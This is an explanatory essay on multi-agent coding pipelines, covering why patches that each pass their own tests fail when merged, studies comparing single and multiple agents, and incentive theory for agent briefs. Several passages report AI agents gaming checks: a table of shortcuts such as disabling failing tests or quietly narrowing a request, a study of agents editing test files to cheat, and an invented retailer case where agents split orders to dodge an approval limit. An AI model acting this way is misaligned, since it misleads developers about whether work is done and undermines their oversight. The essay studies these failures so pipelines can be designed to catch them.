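# When subagents in a software pipeline meet their own goals and the program still fails

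## How parts that each pass can make a program that fails

In a multi-agent coding pipeline, several AI agents share one programming job. Each agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads its instructions, uses a tool such as a file editor or a terminal, reads the result, and continues until it judges its task done. The model only produces text; ordinary software turns that text into commands, runs them, and returns the output to the model. The model's context is all the input it has when it acts: its instructions, files it has read, messages, and its own earlier steps.

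A subagent is an agent that receives one part of a larger job. The supervisor, which may be another agent or a plain program, divides the job, hands out the parts and combines the results. Vendors also call the supervisor an orchestrator, a lead or a main agent. Most coding tools now offer some form of subagents. In March 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such tools, listed the documentation pages of seven products that do, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor.

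A subagent usually sees little of what the main agent has seen. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for Claude Code, it starts with a fresh context that leaves out the earlier conversation and the files the main agent has already read. It works from the main agent's summary of the task, the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code. (Claude Code also has "forks", which inherit the whole conversation.) When it finishes, it returns a result, typically a summary. The isolation is deliberate. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that test logs and exploration notes pile up in a long conversation and obscure the requirements, so it helps to keep them out of the main conversation.

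Usually, a coding agent writes a change, a testing agent writes or runs tests, a review agent reads the change and comments on it, and an integration agent, often the supervisor itself, combines the changes. Anthropic's sample reviewer has no editing tools and is instructed to look at the recent changes, focus on the modified files and go through a checklist that includes clear code, error handling and test coverage. The sample debugger can edit and is instructed to make a minimal fix. For test runs, Anthropic suggests asking a subagent to report only the tests that fail. Each role therefore has its own condition for being finished, which is that agent's local goal.

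Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a looser arrangement in which teammates share a task list and message each other directly. Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents instead when the work involves edits to the same file or many dependencies.

### Patches, merges, tests and interfaces

A coding agent delivers its work as a patch, a set of edits to the program's files made from a known starting version. If two agents start from the same version and work in parallel, someone has to merge their patches, normally with the version-control tool Git. Git compares lines of text and never runs the program. When two patches change the same lines in different ways, it reports a textual conflict and stops; otherwise it combines them and reports nothing.

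A clean merge therefore rules out only textual conflicts, the shallowest of the three layers that *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes. The next layer is the build conflict, where the patches merge but the result does not compile or fails an automatic check of the code. The deepest is the semantic conflict, where the merged program builds and runs but does the wrong thing.

Tests are meant to catch such failures. A test is a small program that calls part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. It checks only the behaviour its writer thought of, and only in the version of the program someone runs it on.

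The last term is "interface", which means whatever one part of a program relies on in another. It includes function names, arguments and return values, as well as rules that may have no line of their own in the code. People have long hoped that clear interfaces would let them work separately. Parnas (1972), a classic paper on dividing programs into modules, opens with a textbook's description of the ideal, in which each task forms one module, nobody is confused about how the modules connect, and the programmers test each module independently. That works if the interface is fixed before the work starts, but agents working in parallel can change it while they work.

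### A price that stays at 100

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example. A service keeps prices in a database, and its functions read and write that database directly. Two agents start from this version without seeing each other's work.

Agent A's task is to add a cache, which keeps recently read prices in memory so that repeated reads don't have to go to the database. A cached price becomes outdated if the price later changes in the database. Agent A handles this correctly by changing the existing update function so that every update writes the new price to the database and deletes the cached copy.

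Agent B has to add a bulk update, a function that writes many new prices to the database at once. Agent B's version of the program has no cache, so the function has no cached prices to delete.

Take each patch alone. With A's patch, a test can read a price of 100, update it to 80, read again and get 80. With B's patch, a test can run a bulk update to 80 and read 80 straight from the database. Both pass. The merge goes through as well, because B only added a new function and left A's lines alone. Then someone runs the merged program:

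| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | none | |
| Read the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Read the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 (should be 80) |

Agent A's patch introduced the rule that every price update must clear the cache, and agent B's patch breaks it, though each patch is correct in the version of the code its agent was working on. It isn't obvious whose code to repair, because B's function could clear the cache, or A could move the clearing to a place that every write has to pass through.

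The failure also occurs only if something reads the price before the bulk update. Otherwise the cache is still empty, and the next read correctly returns 80. So a team could rerun A's and B's tests on the merged program, starting each with an empty cache, and they would all pass. Only a test that reads the price, runs the bulk update and reads the price again will find the fault, and neither agent had a reason to write one.

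Other faults in this family are much easier to notice. In a simpler example by Xia and colleagues, one patch renames a helper function from "wrap1" to "bracket1" while another patch adds code that calls "wrap1". Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the program stops with an error at the first call. The stale price produces no error, and 100 is a plausible price. How often either kind occurs in everyday work is an open question. Xia and colleagues produced such faults at will on tasks they constructed, but almost never found them in pairs of changes that human reviewers had already accepted.

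### Why local success does not add up

The general point fits in one line. Let b be the starting version and p₁ to pₙ the agents' patches. Agent i finishes when its local condition Lᵢ holds, and Lᵢ concerns the program b + pᵢ. System-wide correctness, G, concerns the program with all the patches in it:

$$L_1(b+p_1)\wedge\dots\wedge L_n(b+p_n)\;\not\Rightarrow\;G(b+p_1+\dots+p_n)$$

Each condition on the left is about one agent's version of the program, while the condition on the right is about the combined program. In the price example, G includes something like "after a price changes by any route, the next read returns the new price". Agent A's condition cannot cover the bulk route, which does not exist in its version, and agent B's cannot cover the cache. The requirement fails when the cache and the bulk route are combined, and no agent was assigned to check the combination.

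Adding roles does not help if each one has the same narrow view. Suppose the supervisor sends B's patch to a reviewer that uses Anthropic's sample instructions. The reviewer inspects the modified files and finds a short, readable function that does what B's task asked for. A test runner reports no failing tests. Both reports are favourable and true, but the program still returns the wrong price. Checking the patches two at a time is not enough either, because Xia and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when three or more changes are combined, even though every pair works.

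Experiments by Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* support this. They gave two agents separate requirements that called for incompatible edits to the same code, and in one condition let each agent debug against the tests that would grade its half. Working in parallel, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 produced a jointly correct program in 38% of cases. A single agent with both requirements and all the tests did so in 98%. The researchers chose tasks where combining two correct solutions without changing them fails, so the 38% doesn't indicate how often agents would succeed in ordinary work, but the gap shows that better local tests are a poor substitute for someone looking at the whole program.

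In their breakdown of the failures, 58% of the parallel runs that failed on such tasks had two halves that each passed alone, but no combination of them passed. Git reported a conflict in nearly all of those, so somebody would at least have had a warning. But where the two tasks had to share an interface, 53% of the failures merged without a conflict and broke because the halves disagreed on a name, a function's arguments or the shape of the data.

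Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about safety in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

### What it means for an agent to pursue a goal

An agent "meets its own goal" only in a limited sense. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "pursue" when a model's output would count as planning if it came from a person, and they don't claim that the underlying machinery is similar. In this sense, an agent pursues a local goal because its instructions describe when its task is finished and its training has left it with a tendency to satisfy whatever checks it has access to. Language models often need extra training before they work well as agents, for instance through reinforcement learning, where developers reward attempts that succeed. In programming, the most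 convenient sign of success is a passing test.

This kind of failure doesn't require a hostile motive. In the price example, Agent B does its task well without concealing anything or competing with anyone. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues judged that most risks to organisations came from unreliable models rather than from deception. That judgement may become outdated, but the stale price can occur whether or not it does.

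### Three causes of the same wrong price

At least three causes could make the program output 100 instead of 80, and they need different repairs.

In Xia and colleagues' account of the example, the cause is missing information. Agent B would presumably have cleared the cache had it known there was one, and the fix is to show it A's finished patch or send it a message about the change. Information can also be out of date, which *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) lists as "context staleness", or it can arrive but be easy to misread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places this last problem at the hand-off, where one agent acts on a wrong interpretation of what another knew. If A reports that "updates now handle the cache", B may well assume that this includes its own bulk update.

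Sometimes the information an agent needs does not exist yet. Agent A may not have decided how its cache will behave when agent B starts work, so no document could include the rule. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tried to separate this problem from that of information that exists but is hidden from an agent. Two agents each wrote some of the methods of one class (a unit of code whose methods share data), and neither could see the code that sets up the shared data. One was instructed to store things in lists, the other in dictionaries. The merged code passed 58% of its tests when the agents had a full written description, and 25% when they had only the function headings. A single agent that could see the set-up code scored 89% and 56% under the same conditions. Chacón Sartori attributes about 11 percentage points of the gap between the single agent and the pair to the hidden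 information, and about 16 to the two agents making choices separately. The opposing instructions were meant to provoke clashes, so these figures may not apply elsewhere. The experiment still suggests that sharing what is already known will not be enough when agents have design decisions left to make.

A misdirected goal can produce the same wrong price even when the agent has all the information it needs. Suppose agent B has read A's patch and knows about the cache, but its instructions are to make the bulk-update tests pass with the smallest possible change, and those tests check only the database. B updates the database without clearing the cache, the tests pass, and it stops. Telling B about the cache again wouldn't help, because clearing it isn't part of B's task.

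Extra information can do harm. Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns on the same code. When they let the later agent see the history of the earlier one's edits, overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The transcripts suggest that the later agents often judged those edits against their own requirement and replaced them as failed attempts to meet it. In the price example, agent B would notice stale prices, blame the cache and delete it. The bulk update would then work, but the feature agent A was asked to build would be gone.

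The third cause is a defective requirement. Perhaps the person who ordered the work asked for "fast price reads" and "bulk updates" but never said how fresh a price has to be. That requirement is ambiguous because a five-minute-old price may be acceptable on a shop's browsing page, where 100 would then be correct for a while, but not at the checkout. The requirement would be contradictory if reads could query the database at most once an hour but every change, including changes other programs write straight to the database, had to show up at once.

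Mediratta and colleagues use "contradictory" in a mild sense. Their contradictory tasks compete for the same lines of code, as when one request is for a sort that ignores capitalization and another is for an option to sort in descending order, but the researchers made sure that a single program could satisfy both. An agent that sees both requests can usually find that program. When a requirement is contradictory in the strict sense, no program can satisfy it, and even a single agent with all the code in its context can only guess or ask whoever wanted the prices.

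## Deciding whether to divide a programming job among agents

An agent that writes both the cache and the bulk update has at least seen both pieces of code. So before assigning roles, a pipeline's builder has to decide how many agents should write code.

A team has three broad options. One agent can do the whole job, from reading the existing code to running the final tests. In a single-writer arrangement, one agent makes every change to the code, while helper agents search the files, answer questions or review the result. A helper can mislead the writer with a poor summary, but its mistake reaches the program only if the writer acts on it. With several writers, each agent edits its own part and someone combines the patches. The stale price came from this last arrangement, with two writers.

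### What a division can gain

Speed is an obvious reason to divide a programming job among agents. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's Codex build whole programs, either with one agent or with a main agent that could start subagents. They scored the results with tests that the agents could not see. On NL2Repo, a set of tasks that involve building a Python library from a written specification, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for the single agent. It finished in 19 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the single agent.

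The time saving disappeared on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy they can run. Unlike NL2Repo's tests, which check each module separately, ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The main agent with subagents got to that file later than the single agent did (a median of 11.6 minutes into the run, against 9.0).

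A subagent's fresh context can help too. Lyu and colleagues let a single agent work for 8 to 12 hours, then continued its work with two copies. One resumed the old conversation, and the other kept the code but started an empty conversation every three hours. The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, though the final scores were close in five. In the sixth, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests.

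Dividing a job among agents may also lead to more checking. An agent that wrote the code tends to stop as soon as its own checks pass. Lyu and colleagues reviewed 17 single-agent runs on hard tasks by hand, and all of them ended this way, including runs on a database tool where the agent's tests had never connected to a database. On 16 hard tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by an average of 8.8 percentage points, apparently because the runs with subagents checked more.

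But a single agent can get much of this gain without dividing the job. One added instruction, to try out the original program's whole interface before writing code, raised the single agent's score by 6.7 points. It also raised the cost of a run by about 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the instruction no longer helped and subagents added only 2.8 points, probably because that model already spends longer checking its work.

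### Connections multiply faster than parts

Against these gains stands the risk that the parts will not fit together. A small calculation gives a feel for it. Suppose a job has n parts, each correct with probability p, and m interfaces between them, each consistent with probability q. If all of these succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole program works is

$$P = p^{\,n}\,q^{\,m}$$

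With five parts at 0.95 and four interfaces at 0.9, P is about 0.77 × 0.66, or 0.51. If every part interacts with every other, there are ten interfaces instead of four, and P falls to about 0.27. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how improving the interfaces can help more than improving the parts. In the ten-interface case, improving every part from 0.95 to 0.99 raises P only to 0.33, while improving every interface from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it to 0.70. The number of possible pairs among n parts, n(n − 1)/2, also grows quickly, so ten parts have 45.

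The formula's assumption that failures are independent is a strong one. One badly chosen data format can break several interfaces at once, and agents that run the same model may misread a specification in the same way. When failures cluster, the chance that everything works is usually higher than the product of the separate probabilities. The formula also leaves out repair, which matters a great deal if someone tests the combined program and has time to fix what fails. It is useful for comparing two ways of dividing the same job, but I would not trust it to predict a success rate.

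### Decisions that nobody wrote down

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives an influential explanation of why capable agents get an interface wrong: "Actions carry implicit decisions". Yan works at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In his example, a supervisor has to produce a clone of Flappy Bird and gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario, and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Showing both subagents the full request and the supervisor's earlier steps would prevent some of these misreadings, but they could still choose clashing visual styles because neither sees what the other is doing.

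Yan concluded that developers should by default rule out any design in which agents act without seeing each other's relevant decisions. The simplest alternative is one agent working through the job in sequence. For jobs too long for one context window, he suggested using a separate model to compress the history into key events and decisions, but warned that this is hard to get right. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, separate choices did somewhat more damage than hidden information, which fits Yan's argument.

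Ten months later, Yan (2026) relaxed the rule in *Multi-Agents*. He still thinks that groups of parallel writers see little real use, but he now recommends arrangements where several agents contribute and "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes. The others can search, review, or act as what Cognition calls a "smart friend", a second model that the writer consults on difficult points. Cognition got better advice when the writer shared its whole context and asked a broad question than when it selected what to share. Consulting a smart friend worked well between two strong models, but Cognition's smaller model, SWE-1.5, was too poor at recognising when it needed help.

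Yan describes a "manager" Devin that can split a large task among child Devins it starts. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because children that each change code are several writers. He reports that managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, that agents wrongly acted as if their children had the same information they did, and that children did not pass on discoveries unless Cognition worked to make them. Both essays favour designs that Cognition builds and sells, and neither contains a controlled comparison of one writer with several.

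### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did run controlled comparisons, though mostly outside programming. Their revision of April 2026 covers six benchmarks and 260 configurations, each of which pairs a model and a benchmark with one of five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
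- **Centralized:** a supervisor assigns work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a supervisor directs the agents, who can also exchange messages.

The tools, prompts and total computing budget were the same throughout, so a team's discussions used computation that a single agent could devote to the task. This isolates the effect of coordination, but it is weaker evidence about teams given more computation than a single agent.

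Relative to the single agent's success rate, teams ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where centralized teams raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% because the agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. The largest loss was in a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, and success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 17.0% with a team of independent agents.

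Two of the benchmarks are close to software work. SWE-bench Verified asks for fixes to reported problems in existing projects, and Terminal-Bench sets command-line tasks such as system administration. These are the average success rates, with Terminal-Bench's decentralized and hybrid figures calculated from the results for each model:

| Arrangement | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
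| Single | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Independent | 44.4% | 35.0% |
| Centralized | 50.6% | 27.8% |
| Decentralized | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Hybrid | 51.1% | 29.4% |

The averages cover nine models: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. (The paper's text gives the number as eight, but its results table lists nine.) Each model attempted only 20 tasks per arrangement, so a single result has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the small differences in the table mean little. The models are also several generations old. A SWE-bench fix usually changes a few lines in one place, so the comparison tests whether a team should work on one small repair, not whether agents should write separate parts of a large program.

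Kim and colleagues also estimated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while coordination adds as much overhead as before. Two results on SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern. With a supervisor, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. The exact threshold is less certain because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients. One is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other loses significance once the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. The estimate is still a good reason to measure the single agent first, but it is too uncertain to use as a cut-off.

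The paper's best-known figures are its "error amplification" factors, which are 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized ones, with the single agent set at 1. These are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not counts of failed tasks. Across all six benchmarks, independent agents failed about 63% of the time and single agents about 53%, a ratio of roughly 1.2. The amplification factor on its own also did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for their other measures.

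The formula for predicting success has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains a little over a third of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring the coordination adds little. The formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. For three newer models on a web-browsing benchmark, however, it always wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best.

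### The cost of delegation

Developers don't ordinarily limit a team of agents to a single agent's budget. Lyu and colleagues found that, on randomly drawn tasks, subagents improved the score by about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. When they compared the two approaches at equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, an average run with subagents cost $18.32 and scored 77.4%, while one without them cost $5.69 and scored 76.2%. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points, so a developer who tries each option once could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Using a cheaper, weaker model for the subagents lowered the score below the single agent's and still cost slightly more.

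Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with and without subagents across 354 tasks. With subagents, token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high, and average running time rose in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% on SWE-bench Verified. It rose from 7% to 21% on LoopsBench, which has the longest jobs in the study, but that is a gain of four successes in 28 tasks. Larger jobs seem to contain more work that is useful to delegate.

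*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a much higher, often-quoted figure, warning that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A coding agent working alone also uses far more tokens than a chat, so the multiples from Lyu and Li are a better guide to how many tokens dividing the job adds. *Harness Engineering* recommends keeping one agent until a specific phase of broad exploration where parallel search is clearly better. Specialised roles don't guarantee a gain either. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that in automated code review, single agents performed about as well as teams of specialists, and sometimes better.

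Some of the extra work falls on the supervisor. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) examined one of his own Claude Code sessions, in which four subagents were reworking parts of the same program. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel took about 12 minutes instead of 25. But two of the four worked in the same area, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could start. Garg recommends dividing work by the knowledge it requires, which he calls "cognitive locality", so that tasks needing the same understanding of the code stay together.

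The supervisor's status checks then made things worse. Two of them copied a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the supervisor's context. The tokens cost money once, but the text stayed there and competed for the model's attention in every later step. Garg now tells the supervisor to start two to four subagents at a time, to consider merging tasks if it would otherwise start five or more, and never to fetch a transcript to answer a simple question. He says this advice is based on very few sessions. The claim that the status checks cost more than the duplicated reading was the supervisor's own assessment, and Garg had no token counts to test it.

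### A procedure for deciding

It makes sense to start by running one agent on the whole job, or on a representative piece of it, and telling it to check its work against something other than its own tests. If the result is good enough, the job doesn't need to be divided. If the agent finds the code too large to explore or stops checking too early, a search helper, a fresh session or a reviewer may fix that while one agent still writes all the code.

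If several writers still seem worthwhile, the developer next counts the interfaces between the proposed parts, listing for each pair the functions, data, files and rules that one part relies on in the other. Shared data counts even when neither part calls the other. The cache and the bulk update have no function in common, but both depend on how prices get written, so a list that leaves this out would make them look independent. Parts with many connections belong together. If nobody can yet describe an interface, someone should decide how it will work before the agents start.

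The next consideration is whether a test of the whole program would fail if the parts disagreed. Separate tests for each part are not enough, since both patches in the price example passed theirs. Without a test of the whole, a disagreement may stay hidden until a user finds it, so the developer can write one before dividing the job or have one agent write all the code.

The last step is to estimate the time and money needed to combine the parts. Dividing the job saves time only if finishing the longest part and then combining the results takes less time than one agent would need for everything. In Garg's session, that left roughly 13 minutes for merging, testing and repairs before the saving disappeared. For money, a reasonable first guess is three times the single agent's cost, plus the cost of any person's time spent settling conflicts.

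A job can pass the first two checks and still fail on this one. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data. Its commands are largely separate, and the agents could compare their work with the original program. The main agent wrote the shared code and, after 17.5 minutes, assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents. It then waited for all of them to finish. Only two had reported back when time ran out, and the main agent never began the integration and final tests it had planned. The submitted program compiled, but it lacked some commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

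## Setting the goal of each agent

Once a job is divided, each agent needs a brief, the instructions that describe its part and set its local goal. If a poor result can satisfy that goal, some runs will probably produce one.

### The cheapest way to finish

The table gives a common finishing condition for each role and the easiest way to meet it without helping the program as a whole. An agent won't always take the easy way. The signs in the last column are reasons to look closer, but honest work can produce some of them too.

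| Role | Usual local goal | Cheapest way to meet it | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Its own tests pass | Handle only the tested cases, or change shared code to suit its own part | Code that checks for particular test inputs; unexplained edits to shared files |
| Tester | All tests pass and they run most of the code | Write tests that run the code but check little, or copy the expected values from the program's present output | The tests still pass after someone breaks the code on purpose |
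| Reviewer | Every item on the checklist has an answer | Comment on names and style in the changed lines, then approve | No comment ever mentions code outside the patch |
| Integrator | A clean build | Delete the feature that conflicts, or switch off the failing test | The merged program has fewer functions or tests than the patches supplied |
| Supervisor | Every subtask has the status "done" | Accept the subagents' summaries, or quietly narrow the request | A requirement in the original request matches no subtask and no test |

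The integrator's shortcut needs particular care because few checks come after it. A clean build means the merged program compiles and passes its automatic checks. Suppose the patch that adds the cache edits the same lines as another patch. Deleting the cache is quicker than reconciling the two patches, and if the integrator deletes the cache's tests too, no test fails. A developer can catch this by listing the tests in each patch before the merge and checking afterwards that they all still exist and run.

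A supervisor can also set two agents against each other by giving them conflicting targets. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer, where a stocking agent has to keep products in stock and a budget agent has to minimise the money tied up in stock. When the stocking agent orders more, the budget agent delays the orders. The stocking agent then marks every order "critical", and the budget agent demands the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, so the stocking agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. A software team could create the same conflict by telling one agent to minimise database queries and another to keep every price current.

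### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

This problem is much older than language models. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that wanted to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because customers complained about underpayments but often kept overpayments without reporting them.

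A count of failing tests has the same weakness, because it reflects only the damage that tests cover. Kerr's other examples include managers who hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects, and managers who hope to hear bad news early but reward good news. He attributes such mistakes partly to a fascination with objective criteria and to an overemphasis on visible behaviour. Passing tests are a tempting goal for a coding agent because they are objective and visible.

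Kerr advises first finding out what the current system rewards. For a pipeline, this means reading each agent's brief and writing down the result that would satisfy it with the least work. If that result would be unacceptable, the condition in the brief needs another clause or a separate check.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of these arrangements, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that seems inconsistent can be deliberate. There may likewise be good reason in a pipeline to tell a coder to finish quickly and a reviewer to look for reasons to delay. That can work if somebody has the authority to settle the disagreement, but in the retailer example nobody did.

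Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a measured task draws work away from an unmeasured one. In a simplified version of their model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, and chooses the amounts that maximise

$$\alpha_1 t_1+\alpha_2 t_2-C(t_1+t_2)$$

Here α₁ and α₂ are the rates of pay for each task, and C is the worker's personal cost, which depends only on the total attention given to both. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and attention to it adds as much to C as attention to the first but earns nothing. Raising α₁ makes the imbalance worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected this to reduce the time spent on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than an incentive when important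 parts of the work are hard to measure.

For a coding agent, t₁ might be work on its own tests, and t₂ might be the search for other code that relies on the function it is changing. The tests produce a number, but the search usually doesn't.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

Language models don't fit every part of this theory. An agent receives no wage and has no private cost of effort in the economists' sense. Its operator pays for the computation. Limited attention does have a counterpart, because an agent has a finite context and often a limit on time or tokens. But a developer who wants more work on compatibility cannot offer a higher rate for it, and has to change the brief, the tools, the checks on the result, or the model's training instead.

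In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested how threats and inspections affect coding agents. Five models each worked on 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the written specification and one that contradicted it. In one task, the specification said to ignore case and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test expected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" to fail. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or wrote code that made the contradicting test pass.

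Some agents read that they had failed repeatedly or might be shut down, and others read that a human auditor would review every change to a file. Neither message had a statistically significant effect on cheating after correction for testing several hypotheses. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect, but it doesn't support putting threats in a brief.

Reid and colleagues consider it a crucial difference that an agent isn't accountable for its actions as an employee is. They add that rewording a prompt in effect means testing a different agent. A manager can rephrase a request to an experienced colleague without worrying that the colleague will act like a different person, but a developer who rewords a brief should rerun the pipeline's tests, preferably with several phrasings of the same request.

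In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, it is best to make one person responsible for each task, and to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. By analogy, one agent could make the tests pass while another looks for affected code elsewhere. The proof relies on costs that agents don't have, so this is a suggestion to test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that firms use restrictions where performance is hard to assess. This carries over well, because a coding agent without write access to the test files cannot edit them, however it was trained.

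### A shared goal with different information

The theory of teams, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book, covers the case in which every agent puts the whole program first. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Member i sees information yᵢ and follows a rule δᵢ, so its action is aᵢ = δᵢ(yᵢ). All the members want the same result G to be as good as possible, but none can respond to information that only another member has.

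In the price example, telling agent B to value correct prices above everything else would change nothing as long as B doesn't know about the cache. Similarly, each agent in the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues could not have learned from a common goal which function name the other had chosen.

Radner divides the theory into two questions: who should control which decisions and receive which information, and what rule each member should follow given that division. Developers tend to concentrate on information, but a good rule can help even when information is missing. Suppose B's brief requires every price change to go through the program's existing update function. B writes a bulk update that calls this function once for each price. Meanwhile, agent A changes the same function so that it clears the cache. After the merge, each call clears the cached price, although B never learned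 that a cache existed. The rule makes the bulk update slower, since many separate writes take longer than one large one, but it protects against changes that nobody could have described to B in advance.

### Two patches and two scores

A supervisor must sometimes choose between two candidate patches for the same task. Suppose patch A passes all its own tests but has a 0.30 probability of breaking a caller, which is code elsewhere that uses the changed function. Patch B has a 0.97 probability of passing its own tests and a 0.02 probability of breaking a caller.

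A supervisor that looks only at each patch's own tests picks A, because 1.00 is higher than 0.97. For the whole program to work, the patch must do its own job and leave the callers intact. If the two risks are independent and the patch's own tests are accurate, the probabilities are

$$P_A=1.00\times(1-0.30)=0.70$$

$$P_B=0.97\times(1-0.02)\approx0.95$$

Choosing patch A gains three percentage points on the local score but loses 25 on whether the whole program works. Patch A would be the better choice only if its chance of breaking a caller were below about 5%. Nobody knows this probability for a single patch, but a supervisor can run the callers' tests on both patches and see what breaks.

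### Measuring one agent's contribution

Scoring every agent by the result of the whole program removes the conflict between local and global goals, but when many agents work at once, the score is a poor signal of what each one contributed. An agent may do excellent work and score low because of another agent's mistake, or do nothing and score high because the others succeeded.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's research on groups of learning programs offers a more precise score, now usually called the difference reward. Let G(all) be the score of the program with everybody's work in it. For agent i, replace its contribution with a fixed default, such as no patch, and leave the other contributions as they are. The difference reward is

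$$D_i=G(\text{all})-G(\text{all, with } i\text{'s contribution replaced by the default})$$

If agent i changes its patch while the others' work stays fixed, the second term stays the same because it doesn't contain that patch. Dᵢ therefore rises or falls by the same amount as G. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a score "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever the score rises.

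In the price example, the program could get one point for fast reads, one for bulk updates and three for correct prices.

| Version of the program | Fast reads | Bulk updates | Correct prices | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither patch | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cache only | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Bulk update only | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both, as merged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both, and the bulk update clears the cache | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

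Compared with the starting version, each patch adds a point. But in the merged program, the bulk update has a difference reward of 2 − 4 = −2, because the program would score 4 without it. If agent B repairs its function, the reward rises by three points to 5 − 4 = +1, and G also rises by three, from 2 to 5.

In the same table, the cache also has a difference reward of −2, so the measure doesn't show whose code to repair. A supervisor that removed every patch with a negative difference reward would remove both, leaving a program that scores 3, while removing either one alone would leave a program that scores 4. The calculation also depends on the one test that exposes the stale price. Without that test, the merged program appears to score 5, and both patches look helpful.

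### What the difference reward costs

In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared the difference reward with a shared team score. In one experiment, 20 learning agents each chose a bin for one item, and the group had to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the difference reward used 3.32 bins on average, and agents with the team score used 7.84. Both scores lead agents towards the same goal, but the team score also varies with the moves of the 19 other agents, so it is hard for an agent to learn what effect its own move had.

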